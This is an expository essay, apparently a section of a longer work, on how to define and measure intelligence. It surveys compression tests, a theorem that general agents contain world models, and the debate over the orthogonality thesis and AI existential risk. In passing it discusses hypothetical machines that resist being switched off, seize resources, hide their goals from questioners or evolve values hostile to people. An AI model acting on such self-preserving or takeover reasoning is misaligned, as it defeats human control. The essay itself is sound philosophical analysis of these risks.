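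Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable, so the C-Test uses a version devised by Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that doubling the running time adds one bit. The test also uses only puzzles for which one explanation is much simpler than any other, which gives each puzzle a clear answer and makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) reports that people's scores were closely related to their IQs.

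That is some evidence that the C-Test measures intelligence in people, but the evidence may not carry over to machines. Legg and Hutter make this point about using ordinary IQ tests on machines. A person who does well on them has more than a set of tricks for IQ questions, but a program could have only those tricks and be "next to useless" at anything else.

Compression gives a broader measure. A system that predicts text well can store it in less space, because an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a symbol predicted with probability p. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, with a test of how well it compresses text. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives figures of about 1.5 bits per character for the best compressors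 of the time and about 1 bit for people, who can use their knowledge of the world to guess what comes next.

A large enough look-up table could hold the answers to any prediction test that people can run, since such a test has finitely many questions. So Halmes's argument that no table could pass, because there are infinitely many sequences to predict, doesn't rule out tables in practice. A compression test also offers a better remedy, which is to count the size of the predictor as well as the size of the compressed text. A giant table would then score badly.

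Neither measure includes reward, and a perfect forecaster with no interest in acting could get the highest score on both. Legg and Hutter object to the C-Test for this reason, saying that success in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator". Someone who defines intelligence as prediction could accept this and say that acting well takes more than intelligence.

### Observing intelligence that has no objective

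The C-Test also illustrates Legg and Hutter's more basic objection, that intelligence without an objective couldn't be observed. A paperclip agent that saw no connection between the puzzles and paperclips might leave every answer blank and score the same as an agent that couldn't solve them. Halmes describes how to set up a prediction test as an ordinary environment that gives a reward of 1 for a correct symbol and 0 for a wrong one. The test then measures prediction only in agents that want the reward.

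Researchers can sometimes observe what a system knows, without relying on any objective it has, by examining its internals. They have trained simple programs called probes to read the position on a game board from the internal activations of a neural network that plays the game. This works whether or not the network would answer questions about the board. But a probe also learns from examples, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or the probe.

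Even when a system is willing to make predictions, testing it requires a way to score them. A loss function is a rule for scoring how bad each wrong or uncertain prediction is, and the choice of rule reflects what the tester wants. Suppose two predictors answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. One is always 99.9% confident and gets nine right, while the other is always 80% confident and gets eight right.

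| | Bold predictor | Cautious predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 1 | 2 |
| Bits needed to store the correct answers | 10.0 | 7.2 |

The bold predictor scores better on a test that counts mistakes, such as the C-Test, but the cautious one scores better on a compression test, which counts bits, because the bold predictor's single mistake adds nearly 10 bits to its total. Someone who has to press one of two buttons after each forecast would prefer the bold predictor, while someone who has to bet on the forecasts would have good reason to prefer the cautious one, since a single loss at the bold predictor's odds could be ruinous.

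A predictor that knew the true probabilities would avoid this conflict. If each of its favoured answers had an 80% chance of being right, reporting 80% would minimise the number of bits it expected to use, and choosing the favoured answer would minimise the number of mistakes it expected to make. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that the universal predictor's average number of errors rapidly approaches that of such a predictor. The choice of loss function therefore matters less as predictors get closer to the ideal, but it can reverse the ranking of ordinary predictors.

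The tester also has to choose the test's subject. The Hutter Prize, a compression contest, originally used a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. Legg and Hutter remark that a young child knows a lot about how to interact with the world, but little of it would help compress an encyclopedia. A test on wire prices would also rank predictors differently from a test on chess games. The score therefore depends on the tester's interests even when the test gives the agent no goal.

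### What competence at many goals requires

One could ask what an agent must know to succeed at many different goals, rather than test its knowledge directly. If all such agents need the same knowledge, that knowledge might be a core of intelligence independent of any particular goal. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prove a theorem of this kind about world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous because it covers everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, to mean an estimate of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

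The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Much like a planner, the agent receives a goal and the history and returns an action.

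Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent. For every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

They show that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities. Suppose the bending machine in the workshop jams on 30% of its runs. The questioner gives the agent the goal of either pressing the left button and then running the machine 100 times with at most k jams, or pressing the right button and then running it 100 times with more than k jams. The first press shows which outcome the agent considers more likely. If k is 10, a competent agent presses right, because more than 10 jams is almost certain. As the questioner raises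 k, a perfect agent switches to the left button at 30, because more than 29 jams is slightly more likely than not, but more than 30 is slightly less likely than not. The questioner subtracts a half from 30 and divides by 100, which gives an estimated jam rate of 29.5%.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability, the theorem says that the error in the estimate is at most

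√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 100 runs make a goal of depth 201. With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048, and a hundredfold increase in depth reduces this limit tenfold. Greater depth can also offset a high failure rate, so an agent that often fails at very long tasks must still have an accurate model if it succeeds at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

The model can be poor for rare events. If the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the probability. An agent could therefore be competent by this standard while badly misjudging how likely a fire is.

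### Simpler questions and hidden states

The goals in this proof are complicated, because 100 runs could include 30 jams in a vast number of orders. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that choices between just two sequences are enough. One question might offer a choice between one jam and three clean runs in a row, and the next between one jam and four clean runs. With a jam rate of 30%, the chances are 30% for the jam, 34% for three clean runs and 24% for four. A perfect agent would choose the three clean runs in the first question and the jam in the second. Those two choices show that the jam rate is between about 27.6% and 31.8%.

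Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this condition, an agent could toss a coin to answer every question and still have at least half the best possible chance of success each time, though its choices would reveal nothing.

Another extension covers environments whose states the agent can't fully see. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that in these proofs an optimal agent can move at random after its first action, because it has no deadline and will eventually complete the required number of runs. Only that first action, a bet on the odds, reflects its knowledge. He notes that the result might fail if the agent had a deadline. It also fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the real states, because the agent then doesn't need to know the states.

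This makes the theorem less mysterious, since an agent that bets well on how often a machine jams must in some sense know how often it jams. The theorem shows that competence at enough of these goals guarantees the agent has this information, without assuming that a model was built into it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can't be general without a world model.

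### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then had each agent choose between goals of depth 10 to 600 and estimated the environment's probabilities from its choices.

The average error was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600. For agents with 500 steps, even the deepest goals reduced the error only to 0.155, presumably because the agents' own probabilities were wrong.

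Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The method still worked, and the average error shrank with depth at the rate the theorem predicts, which suggests that an agent needs to be competent only on average. But all these agents planned with explicit models. The questioner saw only their choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

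### A shared core without a single score

The theorem is useful to the goal-free view because it implies that agents competent at all these goals must share roughly the same knowledge of their environment, however they are built. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent can use an accurate world model to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience. An agent that knew the workshop's probabilities and had enough time to plan could make paperclips, keep the floor clean or sabotage the machine.

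This core of knowledge doesn't give a single number for intelligence. One agent might know the jam rate to within 0.01 but be wrong about delivery times by 0.2, while another has the opposite errors. To say which is more intelligent, we have to decide how much jams and deliveries matter, which brings back the weights. Comparing agents by their largest error avoids weights, but then an agent that knows everything except one trivial fact could rank below one that is moderately wrong about everything.

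The core is also specific to an environment. Suppose a warning lamp always lights at the moment a machine jams. An agent could know how often this happens, and succeed at every goal in the workshop, without knowing which event causes the other. If someone changed the wiring, the agent might not be able to predict what the lamp and the machine would do. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

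The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with one narrow goal. In the workshop where the left button always makes a paperclip, the best paperclip agent presses left and doesn't need to know what the right button does. Having many goals isn't enough either if they are all short. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. To pick the better of two buttons, it has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is.

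According to Richens and colleagues, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's older "good regulator" theorem shows that the best controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to do the same thing in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't fill this gap, although people often cite it as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A narrow agent can still have a rich world model, and one that made paperclips by running a global company would probably need one because that task is difficult.

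The method also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given. An agent with a hidden goal of making paperclips might press left regardless of the question, and the questioner would calculate the wrong jam rate. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a policy alone doesn't reveal a goal. Richens and colleagues recover the world model by taking the goals as known.

### What the thesis says about knowledge

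If "intelligence" in Bostrom's sentence is replaced with "skill at prediction", the claim becomes that more or less any level of skill at prediction could be combined with more or less any final goal. This isn't true by definition, unlike the version for planners, because predicting well doesn't involve accepting goals from outside. It isn't false by definition either, because having a particular goal doesn't by itself change the score, whereas wanting paperclips does under Υ. The same holds if "intelligence" means having an accurate world model.

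If a definition of intelligence leaves goals out, a system can also be intelligent without having any. Solomonoff's predictor has no goals, and some AI safety researchers have proposed building systems that only answer questions, to avoid the dangers of agents. Bostrom's thesis neither requires nor rules out such systems, because it concerns which goals an agent could have.

Under these definitions, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that knowledge doesn't determine preferences, so two agents could agree about everything that will happen and still want different things. The theorem about world models can't prove this because its framework assumes that knowledge and goals are independent. A model in that framework contains only the probabilities of moving between states, and goals are specified separately. Since the model is useful for any objective, a well-informed agent could use it to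 work out how to make paperclips, but this doesn't show that the agent could still want to make them once it was well informed.

The claim that a perfect predictor could want only paperclips needs an argument beyond the definition of intelligence as prediction. Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire would provide one. But someone who thinks that there are moral facts, and that fully grasping them would motivate any agent, could accept the same definition and reply that predicting the world perfectly includes grasping those facts.

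## Which sense of intelligence the argument for AI risk needs

The orthogonality thesis alone gives nobody a reason to fear AI. The usual argument for danger adds a claim about how capable machines will become, and that claim uses the word "intelligence" too. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the word means something different in each place, and that the argument fails as a result. (Vincent Müller is a different person from the Müller who searched for the most natural computer.)

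### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument in three lines:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

The first premise of the argument for AI risk, the singularity claim, goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis.

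Müller and Cannon distinguish general intelligence from instrumental intelligence. According to them, writers who defend the singularity claim mean general intelligence, which is something like human intelligence, only more of it. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". When the same writers defend the orthogonality thesis, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

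An argument is invalid if a word changes its meaning partway through. Müller and Cannon think the argument for AI risk has this flaw, because the singularity claim is true of general intelligence and the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence. They allow that general intelligence may include instrumental intelligence as one of its parts. The orthogonality thesis would then be true of that part only, and a superintelligent machine would have the other parts as well.

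To make the argument valid, someone has to choose one sense and keep to it. Müller and Cannon try both.

| Sense in the singularity claim | Sense in the orthogonality thesis | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | Both claims are true, but the argument is invalid |
| General | General | Valid, but the orthogonality thesis looks false |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | Valid, but the singularity claim looks false |

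If both claims are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has a problem, because people can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to doubt that it was worth doing, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. A defender of the thesis could reply that intelligent agents can't reflect on their goals, that they can but don't, that they do but never change them, or that they change them but don't act on the change. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly.

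If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, that intelligence may not be dangerous enough for the argument. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, plays better than any person but threatens nobody because it knows nothing beyond the board. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a chess computer that works out it would win more games with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no humans in the way. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes dangerous only when it stops comparing chess moves and considers its wider situation. They think a machine that can do this already shows general intelligence, so it should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth doing.

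They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may realise that losing a battle would help win the war.

The example is not enough to support Müller and Cannon's argument. The general changes her intermediate goals, but she does so to win the war, and nothing in the story makes her ask whether the war should be won. Omohundro's chess computer likewise looks beyond the board for the sake of the game. Müller and Cannon treat the ability to take in more of the situation and the ability to question one's final goal as the same ability, or at least as abilities that go together, which is the point in dispute.

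Their best reason for linking the two is that separating them seems arbitrary. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that, on the standard picture, could realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They contrast these with thoughts that the standard picture seems to rule out, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, and that some things matter more than winning at Go. They ask why a program that can work out what is relevant to its situation would fail to see that the second group of thoughts is relevant too.

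### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström answered Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He accepts their reconstruction of the argument as a fair summary of what many researchers believe, and traces the singularity claim back further, to Alan Turing's remark in 1951 that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. But he thinks instrumental intelligence is the only kind the argument needs. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to call any of it non-instrumental. He includes ethical reasoning, since a machine with the goal of making paperclips could use a good grasp of ethics to win over a regulator.

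Häggström considers the four ways of resisting the claim that intelligent agents would revise their goals. He rejects the idea that a superintelligent agent couldn't reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He also rejects the idea that it would change its goals without acting on the change, since in AI a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. He regards it as an open question whether the agent would reflect on its final goal. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it more than people, but he calls that a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.

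His main argument is that a superintelligent agent would rarely change its final goal even if it did reflect on that goal. Suppose a paperclip agent wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping the goal will nearly always lead to more paperclips, so the agent keeps it.

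The biologist Patrik Lindenfors argued to Häggström that a truly intelligent agent should be able to rise above the narrow goal of making paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that an agent that did so would never have had the simple goal of making paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some deeper standard.

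He does allow that an argument based on the agent's own goal could persuade it to abandon that goal. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the agent and offers it a choice. If the agent keeps its goal, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If the agent rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The agent rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

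### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström responds to the two lists of thoughts by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program can consider anything that people can, so every thought on both lists is weakly accessible to it.

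Greater intelligence can make a claim less accessible in the strong sense. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a foolish one to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because part of being intelligent is not believing false things. If the Go program doesn't accept that killing all humans has negative utility, that may be because the claim, as the program understands it, is false. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone would have zero utility if it left the number of wins unchanged.

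One could restate the claim so that it no longer depends on the program's goal, for example as the claim that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström agrees that the program could work this out if it were true. But the program's goal concerns Go and not that balance, so knowing this would not change what it did.

The authors discussed the same point on the forum LessWrong, where one of them had posted a summary of their paper under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). On their interpretation, they said, the orthogonality thesis means that an agent can't consider whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. A reader answered that agents can consider anything without being motivated by it. The reader was right about Bostrom's thesis, which says that intelligence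 can be combined with almost any final goal and doesn't limit what an agent can think about. A machine could write an excellent essay on why killing is wrong, believe every factual statement in it, and still pursue its goal of making paperclips.

That removes the apparent arbitrariness in the two lists, but it doesn't show that a capable machine's goals would stay the same. Häggström's paperclip agent judges everything, including its own goal, by a single fixed standard. People, by contrast, seem to have many conflicting desires, which they weigh against each other when they reflect, and this can leave them wanting something new. Häggström thinks this flexibility comes from confusion about what we want rather than from greater intelligence. Even if he is right, a machine might be confused in the same way, and its goals could then change as ours do.

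On LessWrong, one reader offered AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon because it is extremely capable and its goal never changes. Müller and Cannon replied that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that an agent could do so without changing them. That is a fair point about reflection, but it doesn't support their claim about danger, which was that an agent with a wide enough view to escape human control would also be able to question its goal. AIXI-tl is a counterexample to that claim, at least in theory, because it has the wide view and can't question its goal. It needs far too much computing power to build, so it is little evidence about the machines people will actually make.

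### If there are moral truths

Häggström concedes that his argument fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these claims, and he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip agent would eventually discover that paperclips don't matter and stop making them. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

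The philosopher John Danaher uses the name "motivating belief objection" for the worry that some true beliefs would motivate anyone who held them. *Superintelligence 9*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, quotes his assessment of Bostrom's possible replies. Bostrom could reply that an agent's other desires might be stronger, but Danaher thinks this won't impress a committed moral realist, who will say that moral beliefs are the strongest motive of all. Danaher finds it harder to defeat the reply that an agent may not need true beliefs about morality to be good at getting what it wants. Bostrom also suggests that a machine might work without anything that corresponds to our beliefs and desires, which Danaher has trouble imagining.

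Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the standard argument could rescue it by denying that one goal can be better than another. They say that anyone who does this should admit it openly and accept that they can't even discuss with others whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism yet argues about ethics with people almost every day.

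Müller and Cannon also consider an agent that knows what is right but isn't motivated to do it. They say that anyone who assumes this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But a very intelligent agent of this kind is one of the combinations that are possible under the thesis, so the assumption seems to be a special case of it.

Even if the Tall Order holds, people might not be safe. If the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized, a superintelligent machine would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon agree that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse the view.

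### What each side has to show

Müller and Cannon say, in effect, that a machine clever enough to escape our control would be clever enough to reconsider its goal. This would remove the danger only if every such machine questioned its final goal, changed it as a result, and settled on one that is safe for people, all before doing serious harm. One reader on LessWrong imagined a machine that destroys all life, fills the galaxies with computers that prove theorems about Go, and only after 30 million years concludes that Go doesn't matter.

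Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals, but this shows only that intelligent agents can do so. Human history doesn't suggest that intelligence makes people's goals alike. Another reader gave the examples of Andrew Wiles, who spent years trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, a Buddhist seeking nirvana, and Hitler, who all held on to very different goals for a long time. In reply to a related objection, Müller and Cannon said that the results of reflection wouldn't be random, but a result can be bad without being random. For example, the risk would go up if AI systems reflected and concluded that humans had enslaved them.

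Häggström has to defend the singularity claim using the instrumental sense of intelligence. His argument requires that a machine could outmanoeuvre people in politics, business and engineering while judging everything by a goal that it never seriously doubts. He also has to deny the Tall Order, or at least be unsure of it. Being unsure is enough because he concludes only that there is a risk of disaster, and there is one if the Tall Order has some chance of being false and the rest of his argument holds.

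Müller and Cannon make the singularity claim harder to defend than it has to be by writing that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that most people who worry about AI say only that it *could* be, and Müller and Cannon agreed that the stronger version might not be necessary. The argument still supports a conclusion about risk with "could".

### Definitions that judge an agent's goals

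Another way to deny the orthogonality thesis is to include good judgement about goals in the definition of intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) describe intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes something and evaluates it. Health is also a thick concept, since calling someone healthy describes the state of her body and implies that this state is good. They argue that anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to make choices about what is valuable.

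Their examples are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which leaves out work that nobody pays for. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Unlike many other definitions, his test counts physical skill as part of intelligence.

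In all these cases the values belong to the people who set the test, who choose which tasks count, much as an examiner chooses the weights in a goal-averaged score. A machine that wanted only paperclips could still pass. It could take paid work or trade shares to buy wire, and it could make coffee in exchange for paperclips. A definition can therefore reflect the values of the people who wrote it without ruling out any final goal.

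The orthogonality thesis is false by definition only if intelligence requires an agent's own goals to be worthwhile. Some critics of the paperclip story seem to have this definition in mind. Heylighen reports the objection, from Hibbard and others, that a machine that equated human happiness with the number of smiling faces could hardly count as intelligent, let alone superintelligent. Under this definition, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is a contradiction in terms.

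If intelligence includes being good at choosing what is worth doing, the singularity claim must use that sense too, and it loses most of its support. The reasons for expecting superintelligent AI mainly suggest that machines will do more and more tasks better than people. None of them shows that machines are getting better at choosing what is worth doing. Someone who defines intelligence this way could say that superintelligence is safe, but would have no grounds for saying that the powerful machines that companies are trying to build will be superintelligent.

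Calling a paperclip maximiser unintelligent wouldn't change what it did. People who disagreed about the word could still agree that it would buy wire, outbid its competitors and resist being switched off. Defining intelligence as success at an agent's own goals, or as requiring worthwhile goals, doesn't show whether anyone is likely to build such a machine.

### Values as a filter

Besides offering a definition, Heylighen argues from how organisms evolved that intelligence can't work without values, by which he means systematic preferences. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because the bitterness stands in for the danger of poison. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they do the selecting that death would otherwise do.

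Preferences like these also direct an agent's attention, which is how Heylighen thinks people and language models escape the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves a turn for about 60 turns, a game of chess could go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. No player can examine them all, so a good player needs some sense of which moves are promising. Heylighen concludes that intelligence "cannot exist without some in-built valuation mechanism". This claim about how minds have to work is probably right, at least for minds that could exist in our universe.

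Even if intelligence requires some way of valuing things, it doesn't follow that the values have to be good. A chess program's method of evaluating positions is a valuation mechanism, and it contains nothing about whether killing is wrong. An animal's dislike of bitter berries helps the animal, and the same sort of mechanism makes a tiger notice people who are alone and easy to attack.

Heylighen accepts something close to this. He thinks today's language models are safe from hostile goals of their own, but he warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If only the agents that were better at spreading survived, they could evolve values that conflict with ours, and might, for example, compete with us for electricity. These agents would be intelligent and have values that are bad for people, a combination that is possible according to the orthogonality thesis.

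His disagreement, then, is mostly about how language models will behave. He expects a model to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong", because human writers nearly always do. People can test this prediction, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how "intelligence" is defined. The tests would need to cover more than sentence completions, though, because a system that says killing is wrong may still do harm during a long task.

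### Replacing the word

Armstrong replaces "intelligent" with "efficient" because "intelligent" has too many connotations. He says "All human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds plausible, but "All human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems ridiculous. He also quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

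The thesis is worth stating even though it may now seem obvious that an efficient algorithm can serve more than one purpose, because a claim that follows from the meaning of its terms can still correct a mistake. Armstrong argues against the assumption that a very capable AI would be good because it was capable. His version of the thesis gives a reason to reject that assumption without settling what intelligence is.

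The chess computer isn't a convincing example by itself, because it has no knowledge of hungry people, and Müller and Cannon would say that it is only a foot soldier. The word "algorithm" also suggests something mindless, which makes it easy to imagine the program carrying on with one task forever. But Armstrong isn't talking only about narrow programs. His human-level AI has to be as good as an average person at any task, including composing ironic limericks and debating the role of religion in politics. Such an agent would know about hunger and be able to argue about ethics.

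The argument for AI risk keeps the same meaning throughout if "intelligence" is replaced with "ability to achieve goals". Machines may become better than people at achieving goals in nearly every kind of situation, including those in which people try to stop them. A machine could have that ability and a goal that is disastrous for people. People might therefore be unable to stop a machine pursuing that goal. This version avoids Müller and Cannon's objection that "intelligence" changes its meaning during the argument. They can still deny that a machine with such broad ability would keep a disastrous goal, but that is a claim about machines and needs its own evidence.

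Armstrong also argues against that claim. If every superintelligent machine that people could build ended up with the same few goals, this would have to happen even when the builders tried to prevent it. A builder with immoral aims would want an AI that ignored morality and would use every available trick to keep it that way, possibly with help from less capable AI systems with the same aims. Anyone who thinks that all superintelligent machines would become moral has to say that every such builder would fail, which Armstrong regards as very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that there are a few particular goals that people could not give a machine, even though a machine with any of them is possible in theory.

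He also asks why people who expect machines to lose their original goals assume that the new goals would be alike. Accidents and faulty programming could just as well make the goals more varied.

### From possible to likely

Müller and Cannon's charge is that the argument changes its sense of "intelligence". Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accuses advocates of AI safety of changing the thesis itself. Cooper distinguishes three claims:

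- It is possible for an AI to combine high intelligence with almost any goal.
- There is a substantial chance that a powerful AI will have goals that are bad for people.
- Intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so a powerful AI will almost certainly have goals that are bad for people.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the claim about possibility. Cooper thinks that people who accept them then talk as if the arguments had established one of the other claims. This is called a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone asserts a strong claim but retreats to a more defensible one when challenged.

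Cooper partly blames the name. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", but two things can be correlated even when every combination of them is possible. Someone can be tall and light, for example, though tall people tend to weigh more. In a small poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. In another poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility, though an early comment may have influenced them. Cooper also criticises Armstrong for arguing mainly against the view that all superintelligent machines would end up with a few goals. Someone could reject that view and still expect most such machines to be friendly.

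Part of the charge is clearly correct, because the possibility claim doesn't establish how likely terrible goals are. If a thousand companies each built a powerful AI, the claim would be true whether one of the machines or all of them had terrible goals. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good for people, that doesn't show that an AI is likely to have bad ones. Most ways of putting a car's parts together would produce something that doesn't drive, but nearly every new car drives because manufacturers don't assemble the parts at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, and almost all of them want to avoid destroying the world.

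Advocates of the thesis answer that it was only ever one step in the argument. Armstrong opened a draft of his paper by saying that the paper would succeed if it forced his opponents to "put forwards positive arguments" for their view. Yudkowsky lists the thesis alongside separate claims, including that agents with very different goals would all seek resources and that AI might become much more capable very quickly. He gives further reasons to think it would be hard to build an AI with the goals one intended.

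According to the summary in *Superintelligence 9*, Bostrom thinks people might predict a superintelligent machine's goals in three ways. They could look at what its designers wanted, if the designers were able to build it in. They could look at the motives of any mind the machine was derived from, such as a copied human brain. Or they could rely on the intermediate goals that his instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Bostrom therefore isn't claiming that intelligence and goals will be almost unrelated in the machines people build, since that would be incompatible with these ways of predicting goals.

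The answer is a good one for writers who keep these steps apart. Häggström, for instance, put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a hundred years at roughly 10%, and he based that figure on a book-length case rather than on the thesis. Cooper's complaint still applies to anyone who cites the thesis as if it showed that disaster was likely.

Much of the disagreement about likelihood stems from disagreement about how well developers can check a machine's goal. If they could check it as easily as a factory tests brakes, a paperclip maximiser would be about as worrying a possibility as a car with no brakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that any goal is compatible with any behaviour is one reason to expect checking goals to be harder than testing brakes.
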